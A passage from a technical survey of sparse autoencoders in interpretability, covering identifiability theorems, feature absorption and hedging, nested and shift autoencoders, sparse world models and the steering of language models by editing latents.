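Counting active latents instead of adding up their values changes the threshold but doesn't remove it. The true axes use 2p latents on average and the rotated axes use 4p − 3p², so the true axes are sparser if p is below two thirds. Above that, the rotated axes are sparser, but only because both factors have size exactly 1 and cancel in the second rotated latent. If their sizes varied continuously from letter to letter, exact cancellation would practically never happen, so the rotated code would use two latents whenever either factor was present. The true axes would then be sparser at any p below 1. For this reason, theorems about L0 often require factors with continuous values.

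The example has only two latents, but a similar result holds for wide codes when factors are very rare. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that, as each factor's chance of being active approaches zero, an SAE with enough latents can recover all the factors exactly, provided that no two factor directions point partly the same way. In that limit, almost every input with an active factor has only one, so there are no co-occurring factors to mix. Real text is far from this limit, since a single sentence usually has a language, a tone and a topic.

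### Dictionaries with overlapping directions

When an SAE has more latents than its input has dimensions, even the right dictionary may not determine the code. For example, if the three letter factors point 120 degrees apart in a plane, no encoder can distinguish a letter with all three factors from a letter with none.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any trained encoder has an alternative that reconstructs the data equally accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs can therefore learn the same dictionary and still produce different codes.

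Signal processing has a standard condition that rules this out, the restricted isometry property. For every code z with few active latents, it requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. The rebuilt activation must be about as long as the code, which prevents active directions from cancelling or nearly duplicating each other. With all three letter factors active, ‖z‖² is 3 and ‖Dz‖² is 0, so the condition fails completely.

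Checking every combination of latents is impossible for a large dictionary, so Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur in the data. For any two inputs, they require the condition to hold for all the latents active on either one. They prove that two separately trained SAEs that meet this condition and have low reconstruction error will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign. The proof also assumes that the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations and with sufficiently varied values. The latents the two SAEs share need not be the true factors.

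*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a stronger theorem, that the data determine the factors themselves, even when there are more factors than dimensions and their number is unknown. The theorem requires that the factor directions be nearly perpendicular and that each input contain a limited number of factors.

### Sparse connections instead of sparse codes

Many of the theorems showing that the true factors can be recovered rely on penalising the connections between the latents and something outside the code, such as outputs, tasks or actions. They don't limit how many latents are active, so the code itself can be dense.

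In the two-factor example, suppose language affects one output and politeness affects another. The true code needs two connections. After a 45-degree rotation, each output depends on both latents, so the rotated code needs four. The number of connections doesn't depend on p, so common factors are as easy to separate as rare ones. But if both factors affected both outputs, the true code would also need four connections, and counting them would no longer distinguish it from the rotated code.

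*Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to a VAE in which each observed variable, such as the count of one word, depends on only a few latent factors. Its theorem requires each factor to have at least two "anchor" variables, which depend on that factor alone and in the same way. If the anchors are known, the data determine the factors, even correlated ones, up to their order and a reversible transformation of each.

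Moran and colleagues also prove that one can find the anchors from the covariances in the data. This requires that anchors of the same factor covary more strongly with each other than with other variables, and that each factor's variance exceeds its covariance with any other factor. In a synthetic test with seven variables and two correlated factors, their model, given five latents, recovered both factors and switched off the other three latents, while an ordinary VAE recovered only one factor well.

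The anchor assumption is hard to satisfy even for the letters. Common French words such as "avec" could be anchors for language. But "refund" appears mainly in English letters and "remboursement" in French ones, so both depend on language as well as topic. Topic may therefore have no anchors. The method also needs variables that mean the same thing in every input, which is true of word counts but not of pixels.

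Another approach uses the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each latent changes slightly. Zheng, Ng and Zhang proved in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) that choosing the decoder whose Jacobian has the fewest non-zero entries can recover independent factors, even if the decoder is nonlinear. For every factor, there must be a set of outputs that have only that factor in common. Two outputs can be enough for factor A, if one depends on A and B and the other on A and C. The true process that turns factors into data must also be smooth and invertible, with as many outputs as factors. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) extends the theorem to data with more outputs than factors.

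Both theorems use the number of nonzero entries, so they don't cover an L1 penalty on the Jacobian. Rhodes and Lee (2021) tested this penalty in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization* but offered no theorem. They trained VAEs on images of three identical dots, whose horizontal and vertical positions make six factors. Among very similar images, where each factor stayed within 1% of its range from a central value, the penalty made latents match single factors significantly better. Across the whole dataset, it made no detectable difference. A latent might follow one dot in some images and a different dot in others, so it would have no fixed meaning.

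In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) used sparse connections over time. Their example is a series of images of a tree, a robot and a ball. The controls directly affect only the robot, the robot and the tree affect the ball, and nothing moves the tree. A code that mixed the positions of the robot and the tree would need connections from the controls to both latents. They therefore look for the sparsest graph of influences that fits the data.

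Such a graph recovers the factors if the true graph meets a connectivity condition and the past and the actions influence the factors in sufficiently varied ways. The factors must also be independent of one another given the past and the actions, and each noise-free image must correspond to one setting of the factors. The theorem also covers experiments in which someone intervenes on factors without knowing which ones. The setting is close to that of a world model, but the tests used only synthetic data.

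The sparsity can also lie in how tasks use the code. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) trained one dense code for many labelled tasks and limited how many latents each task's predictor could use. They proved that the best such code matches the true factors up to order and scale, even if the factors are correlated. The theorem assumes that for every factor, there are tasks that don't use it but together use all the others. It also assumes infinitely many tasks, with weights that vary enough between them.

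In practice they replaced the limit with a version of the L1 penalty. This brought back the scale loophole, since a larger code permits smaller weights in the predictors, so they normalised the code to close it. On tasks built from images of simple 3D shapes, the method still separated strongly correlated factors, while an alternative that assumed independent factors did much worse.

### Learning from differences between inputs

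Pairs of inputs can supply information that single inputs lack. If two letters differ only in language and the model represents factors linearly, the difference between their activations points along the language direction. Enough such pairs would reveal every factor's direction, even if nobody recorded which factor changed in each pair. But pairs that differ in exactly one factor are hard to collect.

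Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) proved that pairs differing in several unknown factors can also work. Their paper, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, was earlier titled *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts*. One example pairs a pretty, pink, round, matte frame with an ugly, grey, round, metallic one. The descriptions differ in three of their five concepts. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) encodes the difference between the pair's activations and reconstructs it with a linear decoder. Training limits the average L1 norm of the code.

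The proof has two steps. The first shows that perfect reconstruction determines changes in the concepts up to an invertible linear mixing. It assumes that the model represents concepts linearly, that the changing concepts have linearly independent directions, and that the pairs contain enough different changes.

The second step removes the mixing by limiting the average number of active latents to the true average number of changed concepts. A latent that mixes two concepts is active whenever either one changes, so mixing pushes the average above the limit. This requires that, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged together change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, or they could cancel exactly, as in the two-factor example. The proof therefore excludes concepts that are either on or off.

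If all the assumptions hold, the concept a latent represents is also the one it controls. Adding its decoder direction to a text's activation gives the activation of a text that differs only in that concept. But the proof limits L0 while training limits L1, and different axes can minimize the two.

Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on final-layer activations from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. They measured how strongly the latents correlated with labelled concepts, where 1 means a perfect match. They compared the SSAEs with four ordinary SAEs and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the labels. The table shows the results for Gemma, with only the best of the four SAEs on each dataset.

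| Dataset | SSAE | Best ordinary SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words, gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Words, up to two concepts change | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

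The SSAE had its largest advantage on correlated concepts, where an ordinary sparsity penalty most strongly favors mixing them. The linear probe did best on all four of the more realistic datasets in the lower half of the table. On two of these datasets, Refusal and Bias in Bios, the SSAE's lead over ordinary SAEs was smaller than the variation in its own results.

To test steering, Joshi and colleagues added a learned direction to a text's activation and compared the result with the activation of a text in which the concept had changed. SSAE directions generally gave a closer match than directions from other methods. A direction for turning English into French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on words for household objects. The evidence from generated text is more limited. In one test, steering with SSAE directions produced female pronouns at lower strengths than steering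 with directions from an ordinary SAE.

The theorem assumes one latent per changing concept, but in practice nobody knows how many concepts change. When Joshi and colleagues used more latents than changing concepts, the match with labelled concepts fell substantially while steering accuracy rose. So when this assumption fails, a code can become harder to interpret but more useful for steering.

Successful steering is also weak evidence that a direction is the true one. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that many different vectors added at one layer can have indistinguishable effects on behaviour. In experiments on several models, steering vectors kept 95–100% of their effect after perpendicular changes. The paper lists sparsity as one of several assumptions that can make the vector unique.

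### Fewer latents than factors

No penalty can give each factor its own latent if there are more factors than latents. With two latents for the three letter factors, the code must leave out one factor or have at least one latent that responds to two. Superposition can store three factors in two dimensions, but only along directions that mix the dimensions, so reading the factors separately requires a wider code.

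Whether a narrow code drops a factor or mixes it in depends partly on whether the factors are correlated. Suppose an SAE has one latent for two factors, and the second factor is active in 20% of cases when the first is active and in 10% when it isn't. If the latent follows the first factor, the best guess for the second is 0.1 when the latent is off and 0.2 when it is on. The decoder's constant can supply 0.1 in both cases, but the latent's direction has to supply the additional 0.1 when the latent is on. Minimising the squared error therefore mixes a little of the second factor into that direction. If the factors were independent, the constant would be enough.

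*Feature Hedging* (2025) reports an experiment with these probabilities. A narrow SAE mixed the factors when the L1 coefficient was 0.001. Raising the coefficient to 0.1 gave a clean latent for the first factor, but the second still had no latent of its own. An SAE with a latent for each factor learned both correctly despite the correlation.

Limiting how many latents can be active at once can cause similar mixing, even if the dictionary is wide enough. In a five-factor test in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), inputs had two active factors on average, but the SAE could use an average of only 1.8 latents. When one factor was positively correlated with the other four, the latents for those four included some of its direction. They included some of the opposite direction when the correlation was negative, and there was no mixing without correlation. Extra latents remove the limit on width but allow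 other errors, such as feature absorption, in which a general latent stays inactive on some inputs it should represent because a more specific latent covers them.

### What a practitioner can check

Reconstruction error on new data is easy to measure but can't identify the true axes, because a mixed code may reconstruct equally well. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues make this point about choosing the strength of their penalty. A practitioner can also measure whether the active directions in a dictionary are close to cancelling or duplicating each other, and whether separate training runs produce the same latents.

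The last check must cover the codes as well as the dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues trained several TopK SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M and matched their latents across runs. The matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical. But for a given input, only about 40% of the latents active in either run were active in both. A modified SAE with a more powerful encoder reduced reconstruction error by about 11%, but this overlap fell slightly, to 37.5%. On synthetic data with independently drawn directions, the same design had raised the overlap from 11% to 99.7%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training difficulty is the remaining obstacle on real activations.

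If two runs disagree, at least one of them has missed the true factors. Agreement is weaker evidence that both found them, because two runs can converge on the same wrong factors. In the two-factor example with p = 0.8, the rotated axes have the lower L1 penalty, so repeated training could produce the same mixed latents every time.

Other conditions are assumptions unless the practitioner has outside information. From unlabelled data alone, the practitioner can't tell how many factors there are, whether the model represents them along straight directions, whether each has anchors, or how often they occur together. Counting how often the latents occur together doesn't settle the last question, because the latents may already be mixtures of factors. Labels make some of these assumptions testable, but only for factors that someone has thought to label. For example, someone who labels a sample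 of letters for language and politeness can count how often the two coincide and see which latents respond to each.

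## Experiments in which the true factors are known

Researchers who generate their own data know its true factors and can compare every latent with them. On ordinary text, a latent can seem to represent one factor because every example that activates it fits one description, while nobody notices the examples that fit the description but don't activate it. When the factors are known, researchers can detect these misses, activations on examples that lack the factor, and factors that no latent represents.

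The weakness of this design is that experimenters choose the factors and tend to choose easy ones. A typical test has as many factors as latents, and the factors are either on or off, occur independently and point in perpendicular directions. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that a method will work on real text. Failure is more informative, because a method that fails with four perpendicular factors and no noise has no obvious reason to do better inside a language model.

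### Early experiments

The factors were known in the small compression networks in which Elhage and colleagues found superposition. Later in 2022, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger tried to make the neurons of toy networks monosemantic (*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*). They found that training could end in several solutions, some more monosemantic than others without having a higher loss. The more monosemantic ones had moderately negative offsets, and setting up training to reach such offsets produced highly monosemantic networks. Adding neurons to each layer also helped but took more computation. It is still unclear whether monosemantic neurons make a larger model perform worse. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) cites one study in which reducing monosemanticity improved performance and another in which monosemanticity rose with a model's capacity.

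Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019) proved in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* that rotating the code of a variational autoencoder (VAE) does not change the training objective under the usual normal prior, which has the same spread in every direction. They also trained VAEs on images of simple shapes with known factors. With this prior, increasing the weight of the penalty on the code did not improve the match between latents and factors. Priors that treat some directions differently did improve it, including a heavy-tailed one that allows occasional large values. But the scores varied widely among the 100 networks they trained for each setting.

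Mathieu and colleagues also tried a sparse prior on photographs of clothing, which have no known factors. Under this prior, each latent has an 80% chance of coming from a narrow distribution around zero. The codes became much sparser with little harm to reconstruction, and trousers, dresses and shirts mainly used different latents. Changing one latent moved the legs of a pair of trousers apart, and changing another widened the collar of a dress. These results are encouraging, but the researchers judged a few latents by eye and did not give the sparse prior the test they gave the other priors.

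### A sparse layer trained only on the final task

In *SPARLING*, Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2023) ran a much stricter test on a built-in bottleneck. In their main task, the network receives a noisy image of three to six digits arranged roughly in a circle and must list them counterclockwise, starting with the smallest. The training labels give only the correct list, not what the digits look like or where they are. The bottleneck has ten latents for each of the 100 × 100 positions in the image, or 100,000 in total. Ideally, each of the ten latents at a position would stand for a different digit, and only three to six of the 100,000 would be active for any image.

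SPARLING's sparse layer subtracts a threshold from every value and sets negative results to zero. The algorithm sets the threshold from a running average, rather than learning it by gradient descent, so that only a chosen share of values exceeds it. Scaling the values up or down doesn't change how many latents are active, so the network can't satisfy the sparsity constraint by rescaling. SPARLING starts with many active latents and cuts the share by a quarter whenever accuracy on held-out images passes a target, because networks that started with the final, very small share failed to learn the task.

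Gupta and colleagues compared this with an L1 penalty in the same architecture. In the table, the final error measures how far the network's list is from the correct one. False latents are active latents that are not near any digit, and confused digits are those whose strongest latent normally stands for another digit.

| Method | Latents active | Final error | False latents | Digits missed | Digits confused |
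|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 37% | 0.7% | 99.99% | 0% | 50% |
| L1, λ = 1 | 4.6% | 2.9% | 99.9% | 0% | 48% |
| L1, λ = 2 | 0.021% | 70% | 91% | 58% | 46% |
| L1, λ = 10 | 0.028% | 73% | 98% | 85% | 34% |
| SPARLING | 0.005% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

With the weakest L1 penalty, the network solved the task as well as SPARLING did, but its code was useless as a map of the digits. Stronger penalties ruined task performance before the code became sparse enough. The training schedule may partly explain this, since SPARLING also failed without its gradual schedule. An L1 penalty that increased slowly might have done better than these constant ones. The L1 network also had a learned scale just before the penalised layer, which may have left the scale loophole open.

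The other two tasks were transcribing a picture of a formula into the typesetting language LaTeX and transcribing a recording of spoken digits. Average errors in the recovered factors stayed below 10%, except that the formula network never marked fraction bars and often missed parentheses, because it could transcribe the formula without them. Training on a final task doesn't reward a network for representing a factor that the answer doesn't depend on.

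The later layers compute their answer from the sparse code, so Gupta and colleagues could also test whether the latents that had passed tests of meaning controlled the output. They took inputs that the network had transcribed correctly, replaced every occurrence of one symbol in the code with another, and checked whether the output changed exactly as it should. It did in 99.3% of cases for the digit circles, 93.4% for speech and 86.1% for formulas.

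The conditions were favourable. Gupta and colleagues proved that if the share of active latents equals the true share, the error in the recovered factors is at most a constant multiple of the error in the final answers. The proof requires that:

- each factor is a small local pattern, and the patterns lie well apart;
- the details of a pattern, such as how a particular 6 is drawn, don't depend on the overall arrangement;
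- removing one pattern or replacing it with another changes the correct answer often enough.

The share of active latents has to be close to the true share in practice too. Letting two or three times as many latents be active often led to far more confused digits. Yet within a training run, task error rose as the code became sparser and the confusion fell, so choosing the sparsity level by task accuracy alone would leave the code too dense. The layer also makes each of the ten kinds of latent equally common. A version without this constraint confused more digits because some latents came to represent several of them.

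Gupta and colleagues also tested SPARLING on a real problem, predicting where cells cut and rejoin RNA from the places where proteins bind to it. This problem breaks the assumptions because binding sites can overlap and depend on their surroundings. SPARLING identified the kind of site better than chance, but it missed more sites than a random baseline did and did not recover the sites precisely.

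### Absorption

No digit in these tasks implies another, but in language a specific factor often occurs only alongside a more general one. For example, every poodle is a dog, and the word "short" always starts with S.

A little arithmetic shows why a sparsity penalty handles such pairs badly. Suppose the two factors have perpendicular directions, g for "starts with S" and s for "short", each with size 1. With one latent per factor, the word "short" activates both latents at 1, and the L1 cost is

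1 + 1 = 2

Suppose we now replace the second direction with a merged one, (g + s)/1.414, which also has length 1. With a value of 1.414, the merged latent rebuilds the word exactly on its own, so the general latent can be off and the L1 penalty is 1.414. Other words that start with S still use the general latent, with a penalty of 1. Reconstruction is perfect with either code, so minimising the penalty selects the merged code, in which the latent for "starts with S" is inactive on "short". An L0 penalty has the same effect, because the merged code uses one latent for "short" where the original code uses two.

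The reduction in the L1 penalty depends on the specific factor never occurring alone. If it did, the merged code would have to represent s as 1.414 times the merged direction minus g, which an SAE can't do because its latents can't be negative. The merged code reduces the penalty by 0.586 every time the specific factor appears, however rare it is, whereas the rotated code for language and politeness had the lower penalty only when those factors occurred together often enough.

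*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named this effect feature absorption and confirmed it with four known factors. The first was active in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When all four were independent, an SAE with an L1 penalty and four latents recovered them perfectly. When the second factor occurred only with the first, the first latent switched off whenever the second factor was present, and the second latent's decoder direction contained both factors. The two independent factors were unaffected.

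Such holes in a latent undermine both reading and steering. Suppose every letter beginning with "Monsieur" is French, and the "Monsieur" latent has absorbed the language factor for these letters. A count of French letters based on the language latent would miss them. Setting that latent to zero wouldn't remove the French from them, because it is already zero for these letters.

### Spelling as a known factor in a real model

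Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a factor whose true value is known for every input, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts with two or more worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They then examined the activations at that word using a large public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

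For each letter, they compared the best-matching latent with a linear probe, which learns to detect the letter from labelled examples. They scored both by precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that are detected. No SAE matched the probe on a score combining the two. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, as one would expect if the latents had holes. SAEs with a high L0 tended to have latents with low precision and high recall, which also fired on words with other first letters.

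One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and had a combined score of 0.81 out of 1. It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model could spell that word and the probe detected its S. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction matched the probe's only about a fifth as well as the first latent's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

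Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this contribution. Deleting the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than deleting any other latent did. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent for the word therefore also carried information about its spelling, which is hard to guess from the texts that activate it.

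Feature splitting is a milder effect than absorption. One SAE had a latent for words that start with a lowercase l and another for those that start with a capital L. A reader can recover the general factor by combining the two. After absorption, the exceptions are scattered among latents for individual words, and there is no simple rule for finding them.

Chanin and colleagues measured how common this is by counting words that the probe classified correctly but all the main latents for the letter missed, and for which a single other latent aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on spelling. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on other small models. It was more frequent in wider or sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed factor or the main latent fires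 weakly. It also can't cover layers after the 17th, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to another position in the text.

This is stronger evidence than a toy network can give, because nobody designed the activations to produce absorption. But it concerns one kind of factor, first letters, which are unusual because thousands of individual words imply each one.

### Nested dictionaries

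One remedy is to train general latents to reconstruct the input without specific ones. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes an SAE that orders its latents and trains on several losses at once, each using only the latents up to a different point in the order to reconstruct the input. An early latent for "female words" can't rely on a later latent to represent "Lily", because some of the losses exclude the later one.

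The first test used a tree of known factors in which each child occurs only with its parent. As expected, some latents in an ordinary SAE failed to fire when their factors were present, while those in the nested SAE fired whenever their factors were present. The second test used a small language model trained on simple stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female names and words such as "she" and "girl". The closest match in an SAE with 1,000 latents often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue". With 25,000 latents, the closest match in an ordinary SAE fired only on variants of "she", but a nested SAE still had a latent whose activity correlated at 0.98 with that of the original.

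The nested SAE took 1.5 times as long to train, and at the same L0 it reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE 0.4 times its size. Part of the worse reconstruction arises because comparing reconstruction error at a fixed L0 favors SAEs that absorb the general factor. Such an SAE can represent a parent and child with one active latent instead of two, which leaves the other free to represent something else.

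### Hedging

Absorption gets worse as a dictionary gets wider, but a narrow dictionary is prone to hedging, the mixing of correlated factors. In the earlier example from *Feature Hedging*, a strong L1 penalty prevented this mixing.

The penalty doesn't help when one factor implies the other. In another experiment with a single latent, the general factor was active in 25% of inputs, and the specific factor was active in a fifth of those inputs and never without the general one. If we ignore constant offsets, the squared error is lowest when the latent's direction contains 0.24 times as much of the specific factor as of the general one. The trained SAE's latent contained about a quarter as much. A larger L1 coefficient made no difference, because including the specific factor doesn't make the latent fire more often. It also didn't help when the two factors tended not to occur together, and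 the latent then included a negative amount of the second factor.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, and absorption comes from the sparsity penalty. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, whereas absorption stops the general latent from firing but leaves its decoder direction unchanged.

To estimate hedging in real SAEs, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained SAE and continues training. If the old latents contained parts of factors that the new ones take over, the old latents' directions should shift along the new ones. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, this shift was much larger at 4,096 latents and below, but it never fell to zero. In one case, a new latent responded to the style sheets that web pages load, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link them. The measure subtracts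 the shift along random directions, which is a fairly weak control because real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and ordinary drift may follow the directions that latents learn. The trend with width is therefore more convincing than the absolute amounts.

Nested SAEs reduce absorption but introduce hedging, because their first levels are narrow dictionaries. In a test with one general factor and three specific ones, an SAE with full weight on its first level showed hedging, and one with no weight on that level showed absorption. At a weight of 0.25, the two errors nearly cancelled, and the SAE came close to the true factors. On Gemma 2 2B, intermediate weights improved several scores, though one measure of how well latents isolate a concept kept improving at higher weights. No single weight can balance the errors for every pair of factors, because the right weight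 depends on how often the two factors occur together.

### The wrong number of active latents

The five-factor test in *Sparse but Wrong* showed that too low a limit on active latents can mix correlated factors even when the dictionary has room for all of them. In the earlier example, 10% of letters are French, 10% are polite, and 8% are both. Suppose an SAE has two latents but may use only one per letter. If the latents represent the true factors, every polite French letter loses one of them, at a squared error of 1, so the average error is 0.08. If one latent instead represents "French and polite" and the other represents "French", the SAE reconstructs every letter exactly except the 2% that are polite but not French. The merged latent captures half of each of these, leaving a squared error of 0.5, so the average error is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.

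When the SAE can use only one latent per letter, the wrong dictionary has an eighth of the true dictionary's error. With two latents per letter, the true factors reconstruct everything, while the wrong dictionary still has an error of 0.01 because it can't subtract French from the merged latent. Raising L0 from 1 to 2 therefore makes training favor the true dictionary instead of the wrong one.

On real activations, the right L0 is unknown and may differ between layers. In the spelling experiments, the latents matched first letters best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as optimal, because the results also varied from letter to letter.

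### A world model with a sparse code

*LpWM* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) puts a sparse code inside a world model, whereas the networks in the experiments above output a reconstruction or a short transcription. An encoder turns a camera image into a code, and a predictor uses that code and an action to predict the next code. To plan, the system searches for a series of actions whose predicted final code is close to the code of a goal image.

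The model trains by predicting codes, not pixels, so it could reach zero error by giving every image the same code. An L1 penalty would make this worse, because a code of all zeros would minimise both the penalty and the prediction error. Kuang and colleagues instead require the codes to follow a chosen distribution. They take a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, and replace its negative values with zeros, so that on average half the latents should be inactive. During training, they project the codes onto many random directions and penalise differences between the distributions of these projections and those of the target. The target has a fixed scale, so shrinking the codes doesn't reduce the penalty.

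Between 28% and 63% of latents were active in the trained codes, far more than in a typical SAE. The comparison model, LeWM, has a dense code that follows a normal distribution.

#### Planning

A theoretical argument suggests why sparsity might help. If all possible states of a simple world are divided into small cells, each with its own latent, then exactly one latent is active at a time. A table of zeros and ones can describe how an action moves the world from one cell to another, so the next code is a linear function of the current one, even if the underlying motion is complicated. The drawback is that halving the error in a world with d dimensions requires 2ᵈ times as many latents. Kuang and colleagues hoped that a code with many active latents would keep some of the benefit at a reasonable size.

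They tested this by pairing both kinds of code with six predictors, from a single linear step to a six-layer transformer. One task was to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The simplest linear predictor failed with both codes, and the transformers did about equally well with both. The sparse code did better with the predictors in between, as the table shows.

| Predictor | Gain in planning success from the sparse code |
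|---|---|
| Linear, one past frame | none; both fail |
| Linear, three past frames | 11–23 percentage points |
| Linear core with one nonlinear step | 24–57 points |
| The same, with weights that depend on the state | 36–45 points |
| Transformer, one or six layers | little or none |

In an easier task, moving a dot through a doorway, even the simplest predictor succeeded almost every time with either code. So sparsity helped when the predictor was too weak to handle a dense code but strong enough to handle a sparse one. The size of the gain is uncertain, partly because each result is the best from a search over training settings and was tested on 50 trajectories. The sparse model's predictors also end with a ReLU that the dense model's don't have, so those called linear are not quite linear, and some of the gain may come from the ReLU.

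#### What the active latents encode

To find out what the code represents, Kuang and colleagues built a room divided into four or nine zones. An invisible force pushes a moving dot in a different direction in each zone, so each zone is a known regime of motion. They examined which latents were active separately from how large the active ones were.

A linear probe given only which latents were active identified the zone with 94–99% accuracy, matching a probe given the full code. The dot's exact position was easier to read from the sizes of the latents than from which ones were active. The set of active latents changed sharply at the borders between zones, even when the image didn't show the borders, so the model must have learned the zones from how the dot moved. With randomly chosen goals and frequent replanning, the sparse model reached 84.7% of goals in the four-zone room, compared with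 65.3% for the dense model.

This is good evidence that the code as a whole separates the regimes, but not that each latent has one meaning. The probe could combine all 192 latents, and a zone may correspond to a pattern across many of them.

The most telling result comes from a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. To a person, the important distinction is whether the arm is touching the cube. Kuang and colleagues measured how much the set of active latents changed from one frame to the next. If latents 1, 2 and 3 are active in one frame and 2, 3 and 4 in the next, the frames share two of the four latents active in either, so the change is 0.5. They then correlated this change with arm movement, cube movement, and contact between the two.

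At first, the active set mostly followed the arm. A term that penalises changes in the active set between neighbouring frames was then added to the loss. With the strongest version of this term, the active set followed the cube instead.

| Correlation of changes in the active set with | Sparsity only | With the temporal term |
|---|---|---|
| Arm movement | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Cube movement | 0.26 | 0.80 |
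| Contact | 0.05 | 0.61 |

Planning success did not change. Both codes were sparse and structured, but one detected the arm's motion and the other roughly recorded what happened to the cube. The sparsity constraint did not determine which of the two the model learned. The equal planning scores are limited evidence that the codes serve planning equally well, because the goals were only 25 steps away, and Kuang and colleagues note that the task may be too easy to distinguish the models.

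Adding the assumption that the important factors change slowly settled the matter. Bengio and colleagues had listed slow change and sparsity as separate assumptions about the world. Slow change suits a cube that lies still until something pushes it, but the term that enforces it could hide an important event that is quick, such as a brief slip of the gripper.

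## Interventions on sparse latents added to finished models

To steer a language model with a post-hoc SAE, an experimenter picks a latent whose description matches the desired behaviour and decides how far to raise it. While the model generates text, they edit the activations at the SAE's layer for every token. They then score the text for the intended change and for how well it still reads.

The edit itself is simple. The experimenter sets latent i to a chosen value α in the code for the activation x and decodes the result. Because an SAE's reconstruction is never exact, many experimenters then add the missing part, x − x̂, back in. All the other terms cancel, leaving

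x′ = x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

where zᵢ is the latent's original value and dᵢ is its decoder direction. If a politeness latent is at 0.5 and the experimenter sets it to 3, the edit adds 2.5 times the politeness direction. Setting α to 0 removes the latent's contribution.

The formula gives another reason why the texts that activate a latent may not predict the effect of editing it. The encoder determines which texts activate the latent, but it affects the edit only through zᵢ. When someone raises a latent from zero, the effect depends entirely on the decoder direction and how later layers process it.

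The strength of an intervention needs tuning for each latent. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, for example, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) raised a latent for hair while a Gemma 2 model continued the words "She saw a". At low strength the model described a woman in black clothes, as it did without steering. At the best strength it described a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength it only repeated the word "hair".

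A score for the intended effect alone would favour the third output. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, therefore have a language model rate each steered reply from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent, and whether it still relates to the user's instruction. They combine the ratings a, b and c with the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which is zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give examples from their own use of this score. With an alcohol latent raised, a model asked for the French for "good evening" answered correctly and then warned against heavy drinking. It got 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which makes 1.5. With a China latent raised, a model asked about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, recommended Beijing. That reply also got 2 for the concept, but its total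 was 0 because it ignored the question.

### What control of distinct behaviours would look like

Even this combined score can miss side effects. A fuller test would raise each latent of the letter model in turn and measure the change in the share of generated letters with each property. The table below shows invented results for such a test, in percentage points.

| Latent raised (invented data) | In French | Polite | Mentions a refund |
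|---|---|---|---|
| French | +82 | −1 | +2 |
| Politeness | +1 | +64 | +27 |
| Refund | 0 | +2 | +3 |

If each latent controlled one behaviour, the numbers on the diagonal would be large and the others close to zero. Only the French latent fits this pattern. The politeness latent works, but it also makes the letters mention refunds, and in this example it does so more than the refund latent does. Raising the refund latent has almost no effect, even if it detects letters about refunds well.

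The results also depend on the strength of the intervention. A weaker intervention on the politeness latent would reduce the side effect, but probably the intended effect too, so a fair comparison would first match methods on the intended effect. Most steering benchmarks measure only the intended effect and the quality of the text.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and the first evidence at scale

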